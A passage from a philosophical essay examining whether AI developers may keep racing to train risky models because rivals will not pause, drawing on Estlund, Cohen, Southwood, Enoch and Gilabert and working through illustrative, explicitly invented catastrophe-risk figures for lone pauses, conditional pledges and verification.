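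Calling rivals' racing a reason rather than a constraint has little effect on the careful developer's immediate choice. The developer still includes the rival's expected response in the same calculation, and the threshold is still 20%. But the change makes it harder for a company to sound as though it had no choice, because the company has to say how strong the reason is and what it weighed against it.

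## Rivals' conduct as wrongdoing that leaves the standard unchanged

David Estlund, a political philosopher at Brown University, argues that people's unwillingness to meet a standard does nothing to show that the standard is mistaken, even if everyone is unwilling and always will be. His argument applies to a company that admits its rivals' racing is only a reason for continuing but still assumes that morality requires less of an industry in which nobody is willing to stop. If Estlund is right, a forecast that AI companies will keep racing is no evidence that they are morally permitted to.

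Estlund's *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011) discusses socialism and equality. Critics have long objected that people are too selfish to live by egalitarian theories. Defenders have often replied that people need not stay that way, which Estlund calls the "Oh yeah?" reply. He replies "So what?" instead, granting for the sake of argument that selfishness is part of human nature but denying that this refutes a theory that requires people to be less selfish.

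### "Can't", "won't" and "can't bring myself to"

Estlund starts by granting that "ought" implies "can". An inability is therefore requirement-blocking, his term for a fact that shows a supposed moral requirement does not hold. He allows that if a society is unable to do what a theory of justice demands, the theory is false.

A prediction that people will not do something is much weaker than a claim that they cannot, because people often fail to do things they could do easily. In *Replies to critics*, Estlund (2020) gives the example of dancing like a chicken during a lecture, which he will never do but has no doubt he could. If such predictions could defeat requirements, nobody could criticise voters for being selfish or uninformed. In *Utopophobia*, Estlund calls this extreme view "complacent realism" and assumes that nobody will insist on it.

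The harder case is someone who cannot bring themselves to act. Plato's theory of justice requires parents among the guardians, the ruling class of his ideal city, to give up their infants to be raised in common. Parents who sincerely accepted this as just might still find that they could not hand over their baby, even though only their own motivation prevented them. Whether they are unable to do it depends on what "can" means. Estlund proposes that a person can do something if and only if they would tend to succeed if they tried and did not give up.

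The words "tend to succeed" exclude luck. Someone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack at the first attempt, but nobody has the ability to do it. People also can't stay awake for four days by trying hard. The words "and not give up" mean that someone who always gives up on a task may still be able to do it.

Estlund then introduces Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because that is easier than wrapping it and putting it out for collection. Bill has no phobia or compulsion. He is so selfish that he cannot bring himself to stop, though he wishes he had more willpower. By Estlund's test he can stop, because he would succeed if he tried and kept trying. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that his selfishness frees him from the requirement not to dump his rubbish.

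The test does not prove this by itself, since an opponent could define "can" so that Bill is unable to stop, and "ought implies can" would then excuse him from the duty. Estlund treats this result as a reason to reject the definition. His argument therefore rests on the moral judgment about Bill, which most people will share. He uses the account of ability to show that this judgment is consistent with "ought implies can". He leaves open whether phobias, addictions and compulsions block requirements.

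Finally, he asks whether it would matter if everybody were like Bill. He imagines people queuing for a moral opinion on their conduct. Bill pleads that he is selfish and hears that this does not exempt him. Nina and then Kim make the same plea and get the same answer. Even if the whole human race were in the queue, no one's case would be any better. Otherwise, Estlund argues, we would have to accept that if people were cruel by nature, they would have no duty to be less cruel.

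### A queue of AI companies

Suppose the heads of ten AI companies each say that their company is training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards and cannot bring itself to stop. If this plea fails for the first company, it also fails for the tenth, and saying that everyone in the industry is like that does not strengthen it.

However, the effect of one company's pause may depend on whether the others pause too, whereas Bill's rubbish is a nuisance whatever Nina does with hers. The queue example rebuts the excuse "I am as ambitious as everyone else", which appeals to a motive the company shares with the others. But a company may instead say "my stopping would make things worse because they will not stop". This is a claim about consequences, and the queue example does not show that it is false or irrelevant.

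Companies also say they are under pressure. Suppose a company's investors threaten to withdraw their money if it pauses its training run. By Estlund's test, the company can still stop, because it would succeed if it tried and did not give up. Its own staff can switch the run off, though the company might then lose a great deal of money and perhaps go bankrupt. The pressure explains why the company will not stop, or why its directors cannot bring themselves to stop.

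The company also cannot claim the excuse of a chief executive whose board would overrule a pause. Estlund holds that a society can meet a standard only if its members are able to do what meeting it requires. Applied to a pause, the company meets this condition, because its directors are able to vote for one, its managers to order it and its engineers to carry it out.

Government pressure can go beyond making a pause expensive and leave a company unable to pause. An official who hints that a pause would lose the company its public contracts has only made pausing expensive. A law ordering the company to continue would make pausing harder still, but the company could disobey it. If the state seized the computers and finished the training with its own staff, the company could no longer stop the run, though it could still refuse to help.

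Zofia Stemplowska, a critic whom Estlund answers, thinks his test counts too many actions as within people's power. Her alternative is roughly that an action is feasible for someone if some incentive would make them likely to do it, with an exception for people who refuse on moral grounds. Estlund objects that he is able to dance like a chicken even though no reward would get him to do it. The two accounts give much the same answer for AI companies, because a company that would pause for a large enough payment is able to pause under either account.

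Estlund allows that a requirement can fail by being unreasonably demanding. His example comes from Joseph Carens, who devised a scheme in which the state shares out all income equally and everyone has a duty to earn as much as possible before tax. A composer whose great music earned little would have to give up composing for a better-paid job. Carens came to agree that this was too much to require. As Estlund understands it, the reason is that such work is worth doing, even if few people care about it. An AI company that pleads hardship therefore has to show that what it would lose is important enough to justify the danger to everyone else, not just that it strongly wants to keep it. In the running example, where the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both developers race, revenue alone looks like a poor justification.

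There may also be no acceptable way to make people comply. Estlund says that a government should not cut off thieves' hands even if that would end theft, but the theft is still wrong. Likewise, if a government could stop the race only by imprisoning researchers without trial, it should not imprison them, and the companies would still be acting wrongly.

### Excuses

A person can do wrong without deserving much blame for it. Estlund imagines someone who could save several lives by crossing a bridge like the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass-bottomed platform about 4,000 feet above the river, but is too frightened to do it. The fear may excuse the failure by reducing the blame, but it does not justify the failure, because the reasons for crossing are as strong as before and the person ought to have crossed.

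Estlund adds that whether a fear excuses someone does not depend on how many others have it. The fear also has to be what stopped them, rather than indifference to the people in danger. Someone who cannot cross to save a stranger but could to save a cat does not have the excuse. Estlund similarly doubts the excuse of a doctor who cannot bring himself to work four more hours a week for a dozen extra patients, but would do so for slightly more pay than others get.

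Most AI companies that plead competition resemble the doctor more than the person on the bridge. Suppose a company says it could not bring itself to delay a release for safety testing, but has delayed other releases to fix its billing system. It evidently has no general difficulty with delay. A company has a better excuse if its leaders took the danger seriously, looked for ways to reduce it and asked regulators to stop everyone, but were too afraid of ruin to stop first. Even so, Estlund would say only that they deserved less blame. If they were required to stop, they did wrong by continuing.

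### Professor Procrastinate

Estlund still has to explain how a standard can hold when following only one part of it would be a disaster. He uses a case from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, in which Professor Procrastinate has a duty to agree to review a book for a journal and then write the review. He is able to write it, but if he agrees, he will put it off and never finish. Should he agree?

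Actualists say that people ought to do what will turn out best given how they will in fact behave. The professor would not write the review if he accepted, so on this view he ought to decline and let the journal find somebody else. Possibilists say that he ought to accept, because he could accept and write the review.

The actualist answer looks contradictory. The professor ought to accept and write, but he ought not to accept. Jackson and Pargetter reply that there is no contradiction, because a duty to do two things together does not imply a duty to do either of them separately. If O stands for "it ought to be that", then

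O(A and B) does not imply O(A).

Estlund agrees. He says it is good to have steak with steak sauce, but whether it is good to have the sauce depends on whether there will be any steak. His argument does not require actualism. It requires only that, even if the professor ought to decline, it can still be true that he ought to accept and write.

An AI developer can be in the professor's position even when no rival is to blame. Suppose it ought to train a useful but risky model and test it for six months before release. It could do so, but once the model exists, it will give in to the temptation of early sales and release the model after six weeks. An actualist will say that the developer ought not to train the model, while a possibilist will say that it ought to train the model and test it properly. Neither view permits it to train the model and release it after six weeks, even if it predicts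 its own misconduct.

The same reasoning applies to Carens's scheme. If people would stop working hard once the state shared out their earnings, a society ought not to introduce it. But it may still be true that the society ought to introduce the scheme *and* comply with it. Estlund distinguishes institutional principles, which state what people ought to set up and comply with, from institutional proposals, which recommend setting something up given how people will behave. Predicted noncompliance can be a reason to reject a proposal, but it doesn't make the principle false.

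A joint pause in the running example has the same structure. The careful developer's pause makes the world safer only if the rival pauses too, and is harmful by itself. "Both developers ought to pause" therefore does not imply "the careful developer ought to pause", and the harm of a lone pause does not show that the first claim is false. This leaves open how two companies that are not one agent can have a single obligation.

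Amodei believes that authoritarian states would keep developing AI rather than comply with a pause. That might be a good enough reason to reject a proposal that democratic countries stop now, but it does not show that the world would be worse if everyone stopped. His other two reasons against stopping, that AI has benefits and that it may be possible to develop it safely, would count against a pause even if every developer complied. Someone who thinks all developers ought to pause can accept his prediction but has to answer those two reasons.

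Anthropic's two columns fit Estlund's distinction fairly well. The recommendations for the whole industry can be read as a principle, and the company's own commitments as a plan for an industry that will not follow that principle. Anthropic can publish both without contradiction. But it would be a mistake to lower the industry-wide recommendations because Anthropic had decided not to follow them on its own.

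In *Replies to critics*, Estlund explains that a proposal is something a person says to others, and that making one implies that the conditions for its success are likely to hold. A delegate who tells an international summit "Let us all stop, and keep to it" implies that the parties would probably keep to it. If nearly everyone there expects cheating, the delegate can be criticized as unrealistic. A philosopher who asserts that all developers ought to stop and keep to it does not imply that they are likely to do so.

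Estlund makes the same point about sexism. Some men cannot bear to be at a business meeting with a woman. Someone who needs a contract signed tomorrow may have to plan around this, as they would around a late train. But the men are still required to take part in meetings without discriminating, and they would be even if their aversion were part of male human nature.

Planning around wrongdoing can create new requirements, which Estlund calls concessive because they hold only as long as someone violates another requirement. The professor's duty to accept and write the review remains even if he declines, but any duty to decline ends once he is going to write it. Similarly, if the careful developer is entitled to keep racing because its rival will not stop, that entitlement ends when the rival becomes willing to stop. A developer that has come to regard racing as normal for the industry may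 not notice when that happens.

### Cohen on facts and rules

G. A. Cohen drew a similar distinction in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), between principles of justice and rules of regulation. Principles of justice state what justice is. Rules of regulation are those a society adopts to run its affairs, and they should take account of all kinds of facts, including how people will behave. For example, a licensing rule for AI models has to allow for developers who try to evade it, so it may set a limit that inspectors can check easily even if another limit would match the danger more closely. A developer that stays just inside the limit has obeyed the rule but may not have done everything it ought to.

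Cohen also defended a more general thesis, that all principles ultimately rest on principles that do not depend on any facts. Suppose someone says that developers should let outsiders test their models because such tests catch dangerous faults. That fact supports the rule only if developers ought to look for dangers they expose other people to. If this principle depends on a further fact, one can ask why that fact matters. Cohen thought that these questions must eventually lead to a principle that holds whatever the facts are.

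Estlund takes no position on this. He considers it less plausible than his own claim, but he thinks it may be correct, since letting some facts shape what justice requires is not obviously wrong. He objects only to letting morally bad motives shape it. He also thinks principles can describe institutions as well as abstract values, so the distinction that matters to him is between principles and proposals.

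Estlund's narrower claim is enough for the dispute about AI. A duty not to train certain models without safeguards depends on facts, since the duty would not exist if the models were harmless. One can accept this and still deny that the duty depends on whether developers are willing to fulfil it.

Estlund uses an objection to John Rawls to show what goes wrong when a standard is changed to fit people's wrongdoing. Rawls derived principles of justice from an imaginary contract, and people cannot honestly agree to a principle they know they could not bring themselves to follow. Suppose that talented people by nature resent anyone less talented who is equally well off, and that their resentment would undermine equal institutions. The parties to the contract would then agree to reward talent, and on Rawls's theory their agreement would count as perfect justice. Estlund accepts that a society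 might have good reason to give way to the resentment, but he denies that the result would be justice.

A safety standard that AI companies negotiated among themselves could have the same fault. If each company signed only what it was sure to keep to under competitive pressure, the standard might be the best one available, and every company might fully meet it. But it would be low because the companies were unwilling to commit to more, so meeting it would not show that they had behaved as they should.

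In his 1992 lecture *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, Cohen also tested an argument for a policy by asking whether the people whose choices make the argument true could use it to justify the policy to those affected.

### Motives that nobody could have changed

Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, grants that Bill is required to stop dumping his rubbish but objects to extending the argument from Bill to everyone. The queue shows that a motive does not become an excuse by being typical, but a typical motive need not be part of human nature. Most people could not bring themselves to arrive at the office naked, but their reluctance comes from a social norm, and they could have overcome it by spending time with naturists. Southwood proposes that a feature belongs to human nature only if the person could have done little or nothing in the past to change it.

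Southwood then imagines that Bill's selfishness meets this condition. Bill could have taken anti-dumping classes and read about the environmental damage that dumping does, but he would almost certainly still have been unable to bring himself to stop. Southwood thinks it far from obvious that this Bill acts wrongly when he dumps his rubbish. If Bill does not act wrongly, then it does matter whether an incapacity is part of human nature.

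Estlund gives two possible answers in his 2011 article. Even a Bill who could not change his character would succeed if he tried and did not give up, so he counts as able. And if we are reluctant to condemn him, that may be because he has an excuse, not because he has no duty. Estlund also argues, following Kant, that people keep their claim to justice from us even if we are not disposed to honour it. Bill's neighbours have the same complaint about the rubbish whether or not he could have become a better person. These arguments are good grounds for holding that Bill still has the duty, but they do not settle whether it is fair to address a requirement to someone who never had any chance of caring about it.

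The disagreement matters little for AI companies, because Southwood thinks unalterable motives are extremely rare. Selfish people can change, as Scrooge does, even if they seldom do. He therefore recommends the reply that Estlund passed over, which is to say "Oh yeah?" to people who claim they can't bring themselves to act. That reply easily applies to a company under commercial pressure, because even if it can't bring itself to disappoint its investors now, it could have raised less money earlier, or on terms that allowed for delays.

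Southwood raises a further objection in *The possibility of wildly unrealistic justice and the principle/proposal distinction*. As Estlund recounts it, Southwood imagines another Bill, who arranges things (in Estlund's version, with an interfering robot) so that he will fail to put his rubbish out even if he tries. This Bill really is unable to comply, but it seems odd that he should escape the requirement by scheming when the lazy Bill does not. If the scheming Bill is still required to put his rubbish out, "ought" does not imply "can".

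Estlund replies that the scheming Bill did wrong when he set up the robot, so we need not say that he also violates an impossible requirement every week. Estlund treats drunk drivers the same way. A driver who was asleep at the wheel could not have steered away from the other car, but he should not have driven drunk. Similarly, a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall them when the model turns out to be dangerous. On Estlund's account, the developer did wrong by publishing them without adequate safeguards, and that wrong is serious enough without a further duty to do the impossible.

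### Whether the standard is any use

Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord made a broader case in 2020 for what they call "real world" political philosophy. According to Estlund, they hold that what people might willingly do is one of the circumstances that give justice its purpose, and that principles designed for better people offer little help to actual people. They also question whether assuming away the conditions we face is any less arbitrary than taking them into account.

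Estlund answers that his principles are addressed to people as they are. Someone who has saved too little for retirement should perhaps start saving more now, but they also should have saved enough from the beginning. That earlier requirement is no guide to making up the shortfall, yet nobody concludes that it applied to a different person. He also argues that if justice were only the best response to how people will behave, a society with the best possible institutions for coping with widespread and incurable racism would have perfectly just institutions, which he finds hard to believe.

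This is a good reason to keep the standard, but it does not make the standard a guide to action. Brennan and Sayre-McCord are right that someone who must choose between two imperfect options needs to know which is better, and that being told "neither is just" does not help. Estlund accepts that such comparisons exist and denies that he ever ruled them out. Wiens (2022), reviewing Ben Laurence's book *Agents of Change*, credits Laurence with showing that any theory of justice must address how to respond justly to wrongdoing, and so must allow for some noncompliance.

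The two sides also disagree about the effects of high standards. Brennan and Sayre-McCord warn that high standards can demoralise people. Estlund grants this but warns that too much concern for realism is also dangerous, since it might have delayed the abolition of slavery. Neither side measures these effects, and both could occur among AI developers. A demand that every company stop might make a partial agreement look worthless, or it might keep people pressing for more than the companies now offer.

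### When somebody else will do wrong

Enoch (2018), in *Against Utopianism*, accepts nearly all of Estlund's argument but thinks it misses the main worry about unrealistic theories. You can't escape a duty by saying that you won't fulfil it, but politics always involves more than one agent, and one agent's predicted wrongdoing can change what *another* ought to do. Enoch gives Professor Procrastinate an assistant who decides which requests to accept. The professor can't escape his duty by predicting his own laziness, but the assistant, who knows the professor won't write the review, ought to decline the request for him.

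A rival that will not stop is like the professor, and the careful developer is like the assistant. This is close to Lawford-Smith's view that other people's motivation counts as an obstacle for an agent while the agent's own does not. Enoch notes a possible exception, which he credits to Talia Fisher. Some duties hold only if others do their part, so if I announce that I will not do mine, the others may give up too, which would end my duty. A developer that declares it will never pause could in this way undo an agreement that depends on everyone's participation.

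Another person's wrongdoing can also add to one's duties. If a child is drowning and a lifeguard is on duty, a bystander may not have to jump in, but he does have to if he knows that the lifeguard won't. Enoch thinks that the bystander should respond to the fact that the lifeguard won't jump in, and that it makes no difference that she is violating a duty. By the same reasoning, a rival's racing could oblige the careful developer to do more safety research or give the public more warning, even if it also made pausing alone pointless.

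In his reply, Estlund agrees that decent people should take account of "violations by the bad guy" when deciding what to do. He thinks this is so obvious that he never tried to argue against it, and he objects only if Enoch means that political philosophy is mainly about such cases. His theory therefore supports condemning the rival and keeping the requirement that both developers pause, but it does not settle whether the careful developer should pause alone, which would be just as risky if the rival were doing nothing wrong.

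## Rivals' conduct as a limit that developers must work to loosen

A careful developer that decides not to pause alone must still decide what else to do about the race. Pablo Gilabert, who worked out the distinction between hard and soft constraints with Lawford-Smith, argues that when an obstacle to a just outcome can change over time, people may have a duty to change it. On this view, a developer may be right that its rivals will race this year and still have a duty to do a good deal to make them less likely to race next year.

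In *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), Gilabert takes up the complaint that ambitious theories of justice are unrealistic. He keeps the demanding principles and asks how people could become able to meet them. Some philosophers instead lower the principles until people can practicably follow them, which risks accepting a rotten status quo. Others say that feasibility has no bearing on what justice requires, which leaves it unclear how anyone should act on their theories. *Justice and Feasibility* gives the fullest statement of a position Gilabert developed in earlier articles, including one on socioeconomic human rights (2009) and *Feasibility and Socialism* (2011), which discusses Cohen.

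### Feasible now and feasible later

Gilabert distinguishes evaluative judgments, which rank outcomes as though all of them were feasible, from prescriptive judgments, which are about what people should do given the constraints they face now. Suppose the fairest economy would educate poor children well and supplement the wages of the less talented, but only the education is feasible now. People should then provide the education. The ranking still matters because the wage supplement may become feasible later, and people who remember that fairness calls for it will look for ways to make it feasible.

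In the running example, a joint pause comes first in the evaluative ranking, with a 2% chance of catastrophe. Injustice also has an evaluative and a prescriptive sense. An industry in which everyone races is unjust in the evaluative sense, because we can conceive of a better state of affairs. The careful developer acts unjustly in the prescriptive sense only if it fails to do something it could and ought to do. It can therefore call the race unjust without implying that its own conduct is unjust, provided it is doing what it ought to do to end the race.

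Estlund's distinction between principles and proposals is similar, but Gilabert pays more attention to time. He imagines a society at P that wants to reach R, the best outcome, but can't get there directly. It can move to S or Q. S is better in itself, but only Q leads to R. If the society looks only at what is feasible now, it will choose S and lose its chance of R. For instance, a party leader called Celeste could join a less progressive party in an alliance that would win the next election and pass some reforms, but make deeper reform unlikely for years. If she waits, her party may be able to lead an alliance of its own.

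An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it can get its rivals to sign a voluntary safety code next month, but governments would take the code as a reason not to legislate. Holding out for inspections required by law would leave the industry without common rules for a while, but it might still be the better plan.

Gilabert uses the term "dynamic duty" for a duty to change present circumstances so that a desirable outcome becomes achievable, or more achievable, later. This duty depends on what he calls dynamic power, the extent to which an agent can now change its circumstances so that it will be more or less able to determine whether the outcome occurs. For example, workers campaigned for the vote and then used it to press for minimum pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces.

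Gilabert (2008) had applied the idea to world poverty nine years earlier, in *Global Justice and Poverty Relief in Nonideal Circumstances*. He considers the argument that rich countries have no stringent duties of justice to the world's poor because international institutions are weak and few people feel much solidarity with foreigners. He accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. He argues that institutions and motives should follow from the basic principles of justice, and that people have reason to create them where they are missing. By the same reasoning, because no body can stop all AI developers, a careful developer has reason to work on creating one.

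The obstacles can include the agent's own character. Lawford-Smith leaves an agent's own unwillingness out of her measure of feasibility, but Gilabert thinks a worker's tendency to free-ride makes it less feasible for her to join a strike, though she is still able to. A company might therefore plead weakness of will, but if it can change that weakness, it has a duty to do so. Gilabert adds that some dynamic duties are duties to make oneself less powerful, and suggests nuclear disarmament as an example. A developer might similarly give an outside body the power to stop its training runs, so that its own executives could not yield to temptation later.

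### What a developer that continues would owe

How a careful developer should try to change its rivals' conduct depends on why they would refuse to pause. One rival may be willing to stop but afraid of stopping alone. The careful developer can reduce that fear with a conditional pledge, a public commitment to pause if specified rivals pause too. Another rival may doubt that anyone would keep such a promise. It needs a way to check, such as inspectors with access to data centres or records of how much computing power each company has used. These checks take time to develop and test, so a developer that waits until everyone wants to pause will start too late.

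Some rivals will refuse any offer, but binding rules can still change their conduct. This gives the careful developer a reason to support such rules even when they would cost it money. Similarly, citizens who give to the poor while their neighbours do not can keep giving and also campaign for a tax that makes their neighbours contribute.

A careful developer also has to disclose the risks of its own models. Rivals, legislators and the public are unlikely to accept the losses a pause would bring if they do not know about the danger, and the developer may have the best evidence of it. Gilabert adds the democratic reason that painful choices are less troubling when the people who will live with the consequences make them. He also observes that people are more open to large changes in a crisis. That is a reason to draft an agreement and prepare the means of inspection before a serious accident.

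Developers must also consider more than one kind of agreement. Gilabert complains that both critics and supporters of socialism have identified it with central planning, so when planning failed, many people concluded that the ideal of equality had failed too. He recommends going back to the principle and looking for another way to carry it out. If a complete halt to training proves unattainable, the principle that developers should not expose the public to catastrophic risk might still support a limit on the size of training runs, or a fixed period of outside testing before release.

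### A conditional pledge in the running example

Suppose the careful developer keeps training but publicly offers to stop if its rival does, and the rival has a 15% chance of accepting. If the rival accepts, both pause and the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If it refuses, both race and the chance is 10%, the same as without the offer. The overall chance is 0.15 × 2% + 0.85 × 10%, or 8.8%. That is slightly below the 9% chance if the developer publicly pauses alone and the rival has a 30% chance of following.

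The pledge is half as likely to succeed as the lone pause, but it leads to a lower overall risk because a refused pledge leaves the risk at 10%, while a lone pause that the rival ignores raises it to 12%. If the rival accepts the pledge with probability *a*, the chance of catastrophe is 10% − 8% × *a*. This is lower than the risk from racing if *a* is above zero, and lower than the risk from the lone pause if *a* is above 12.5%. If better inspection methods raised the acceptance rate to 40%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6.8%.

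| What the careful developer does | Chance that the rival pauses | Risk if the rival does not pause | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Pauses publicly and alone | 30% | 12% | 9% |
| Offers a conditional pledge | 15% | 10% | 8.8% |
| Offers the pledge with better means of inspection | 40% | 10% | 6.8% |

In this example, the work on inspection lowers the risk by two percentage points, the difference between the last two rows. It would still be worth doing if it delayed the pledge, as long as the delay added less than two points of risk.

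All these figures are invented, and the calculation depends on several assumptions. The most important is that each side can verify whether the other has stopped. Suppose that one in five rivals that accept the pledge would go on training in secret. An accepted pledge would then carry a 4% risk of catastrophe instead of 2%, because the careful developer would sometimes be pausing alone. At the 15% acceptance rate, the overall risk would rise to 9.1%, making the lone public pause slightly safer than offering the pledge. If four in five would cheat, an accepted pledge would be no safer than racing.

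The calculation also assumes that the careful developer would keep its word and could stop quickly, that the offer would not lead the rival to speed up, and that there are only two developers. If the pledge needed three rivals to accept, and each independently had a 40% chance of doing so, the chance of all three accepting would be only 6.4%. The calculation further assumes that a rival is less likely to accept the pledge than to match a lone pause. This is plausible because a pledge is easy to make, so it is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause that is already losing the developer money.

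People who distrust the probabilities can still compare the options. Gilabert suggests that when the stakes are extremely high and nobody can assign probabilities, it may be appropriate to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. In the running example, racing and pausing alone tie under that rule, because either can lead to a 12% risk. A conditional pledge that both sides can verify is better, because its worst result is 10%. Without verification, the pledge's worst result is also 12%.

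### Telling work from good intentions

Most companies could say that they would like a pause if others joined in, but judging whether a company has done enough to bring one about is harder. Drawing on Gilabert's definition of dynamic power, we can ask whether the developer took the steps that, on the evidence it had, would most raise the chance of a joint pause without placing an unreasonable burden on it. This test is better than requiring success, since a rival may refuse a fair offer, or requiring only sincerity, since a sincere company may do nothing.

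Outsiders can largely check whether a developer is working to make a joint pause possible. They can see whether its pledge names the companies that have to stop, the kind of training they have to stop, the evidence that would count, and how many days the developer would take to follow. A rival can't accept a pledge without these details, and "We would welcome a coordinated pause" includes none of them. Outsiders can also check how many engineers work on verification and which bills the company's lobbyists support and oppose. A company that funds research on inspection while lobbying against an inspection law may have made a joint pause less likely on balance.

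Anthropic's policy meets this standard only in part. It sometimes requires reports on the company's public warnings and lobbying, which give outsiders a record to judge, but it sets no minimum. Its promise to match careful competitors resembles a conditional pledge, but the promise names no competitors, so a rival that wanted to accept would not know exactly what to do.

### Whether feasibility can change over time

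Wiens objects to the idea behind dynamic duties. As Silva reports the objection, if people could reach an outcome later by taking the right steps now, that outcome is already feasible, though by a long and complicated route. Taking those steps therefore does not turn an infeasible outcome into a feasible one.

Silva replies with the example of same-sex marriage in the United States. Support rose from 12.6% in 1988 to 54.9% in 2014, and the Supreme Court legalised it nationwide in 2015. Many people changed their minds, but younger and more tolerant generations were also replacing older ones. In 2017, 73% of people born between 1981 and 1996 supported it, compared with 41% of those born between 1928 and 1945. Silva concludes that legalisation had low feasibility in the 1980s, even by some complicated route, and became much more feasible later.

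This shows that feasibility can change, but it helps less with dynamic duties than it seems to. Nobody has a duty to replace one generation with the next, because that happens without anyone's effort. A dynamic duty requires a change that the agent can cause, and Gilabert has a simpler answer for such changes. He accepts saying either that people can already reach an end by a series of steps or that the early steps give them a new ability. He thinks the two differ only in terminology. Either way, a careful developer that could make a joint pause more likely by building a system of inspection has the same reason to build it. If anything, Wiens's wording gives the developer less of an excuse, because the developer could no longer say that a joint pause is infeasible for now.

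Critics also object that nobody can know what will be feasible in the distant future. Silva attributes this objection to Wiens and to David Miller, who points out that a generation that takes the first step towards justice cannot tell whether its descendants will take the rest. Silva accepts the objection for forecasts several centuries ahead but not for a few decades. His example is sunrise laws, which take effect many years after legislators pass them. An American constitutional amendment to ban meat advertising would have little chance of passing if it took effect at once, but it might have a better chance if it took effect in 50 years. It would then be hard to repeal, so its supporters would not need to predict much about the intervening years.

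Developers could try something similar by agreeing now to rules that apply only once a model reaches a stated level of capability. But the delay may reassure them less than it reassures voters, because many who vote for a law that starts in 50 years will never live under it, whereas an AI company may expect to reach the threshold within a year or two. Silva also notes that such delayed ("sunrise") laws work poorly where a simple majority can repeal them, and a company can rewrite its own safety policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

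AI developers are at least planning over years, not centuries, though a fast-moving industry is hard to predict even a year ahead. Gilabert argues that this kind of ignorance is itself a soft constraint, which people may have a duty to reduce, so a developer that doesn't know how its rivals would answer an offer should try to find out. Gilabert adds that the future of the status quo is also uncertain, so a developer that keeps racing because it can't predict the effects of a pledge can't predict the effects of racing either.

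### Proposals that will probably fail

Estlund allows standards of justice to be unrealistic but expects more realism from proposals, because proposing something implies that it is likely to work. One response is that people should sometimes pursue unrealistically optimistic proposals as well. In *Doing Our Best*, Tremblay D’Ettorre similarly asks whether, in the climate crisis, people can have a duty to work towards a desirable but infeasible state of affairs.

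Optimism may be worthwhile for several reasons. Estimates of what is politically possible are often wrong, and Gilabert (2008) points out that leaders have sometimes carried out ambitious projects that nearly everyone had dismissed. Discussing a proposal can also improve its chances, because people who hear about it may come to take it seriously. And people who expect to fail may give up before they learn whether they would have failed.

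This argument is strongest when a failed attempt would do little harm, because long odds are then a poor reason to abandon the attempt. In the running example, a conditional pledge with only a 5% chance of acceptance still reduces the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 9.6%, whereas a lone pause with the same chance of being followed raises it to 11.5%. Gilabert makes the same point about long odds with the example of a psychopath who says he will kill your son unless you draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack. You cannot have an obligation to draw that card, or at least it would be awkward to say so, but you should certainly pick a card.

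Even a pledge has some drawbacks. Officials and campaigners have limited time, and if they spend years demanding a worldwide halt, they might miss the chance to win a licensing law. Gilabert considers the objection that ambitious ideals lead people to rush into doomed projects and then become apathetic. He answers that his approach already takes the chances of success into account. This is a good answer as long as people estimate those chances honestly, but hopeful campaigners may not. A developer can avoid the false implication that worries Estlund by saying openly that its offer will probably be refused, but saying so may make refusal more likely.

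### "We are working on it"

A developer could use its dynamic duty as an excuse to race indefinitely. It could publish a pledge, fund some research on verification, speak in favour of regulation and continue as before, always arguing that a joint pause is not feasible yet.

Gilabert's account does not make this a sufficient defence, because a dynamic duty adds to what an agent owes now without cancelling any of it. He imagines Celeste deciding whether to stay on as party leader. At her best, she would achieve more than her successor, but after so long in power she is more likely to become corrupt. Even if she ought to step down, he thinks she should regret giving up the better outcome, strengthen her resistance to corruption and try to change the rules that encourage it. Similarly, if a careful developer is entitled to keep racing, that is because a lone pause would make things worse, and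 the developer must also work towards a joint pause. If a lone pause would make the world safer, no amount of such work would justify racing.

Developers also argue that they have to stay at the frontier to influence the rest of the industry. In Gilabert's chart, racing is then Q, a worse position now that leads to R later. He gives several reasons why such a plan can fail. Q may perpetuate itself instead of giving way to R, lead to a catastrophe on the way, or violate people's rights for the sake of a future benefit. The first danger is especially relevant to AI companies. Each year of racing can bring a company more investors who expect growth and more customers who depend on its next model, which makes pausing harder. A developer that takes its dynamic duty seriously would have to avoid adding to these pressures while it tries to change its rivals' conduct.

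Delay also increases the total risk. If the 10% risk applies to each generation of models and the race continues for five generations, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If both developers kept the risk at 2% per generation, the chance would be about 10%. A developer that expects to make a joint pause feasible "eventually" therefore needs to say how many generations it will wait, what progress it expects by then, and what it will do if its rivals still refuse.

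## Whether every developer can plead the others' conduct

The running example has so far had one careful developer and one rival, but in practice each company is a rival to all the others. If the expectation that others will race excuses one company from pausing, it seems to excuse every company, and nobody is to blame when the race continues. Estlund's queue does not answer this objection, because the plea is about consequences, not motives, and may be true of each developer.

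### Predictions that make each other true

Suppose that both developers in the running example care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and that each puts the other's chance of pausing at 10%, whatever it does itself. That is below the threshold of one in six. Each calculates that the chance of catastrophe is 11% if it pauses and 10.2% if it races, so both race. Each then sees the other racing, as it predicted. Neither made an arithmetic mistake, but they face a 10% risk, when it would have been 2% if both had paused.

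Now suppose each developer thinks the other has a 20% chance of pausing. Pausing then carries a 10% risk and racing a 10.4% risk, so both pause and the risk falls to 2%. The only change is that each thinks the other is slightly more likely to pause, since their aims and technology are the same as before.

Once the developers expect a joint pause, it is as stable as a race. A developer that is sure the other will pause faces a 2% risk if it pauses too and 12% if it races, so it has no reason to race. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that neither developer can lower the risk by changing only its own choice. The joint pause can hold even if each developer doubts that the other will pause, because racing becomes the safer choice only for a developer that is more than 83% confident that the other will race.

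A developer that cites its rival's racing as proof that it was right therefore knows what the rival does when the rival expects a race, but not what the rival would do if it expected a pause.

The plea is also false for some of the companies that might make it. A company that would race even if it were sure the others would stop is not racing because it expects them to race. If every developer would stop once it was sure the others would, and all of them knew this, none could use the plea, because none would have grounds to expect a race. But a company that intends to race regardless also has good reason to claim that it would stop if others did.

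### A piano on a child

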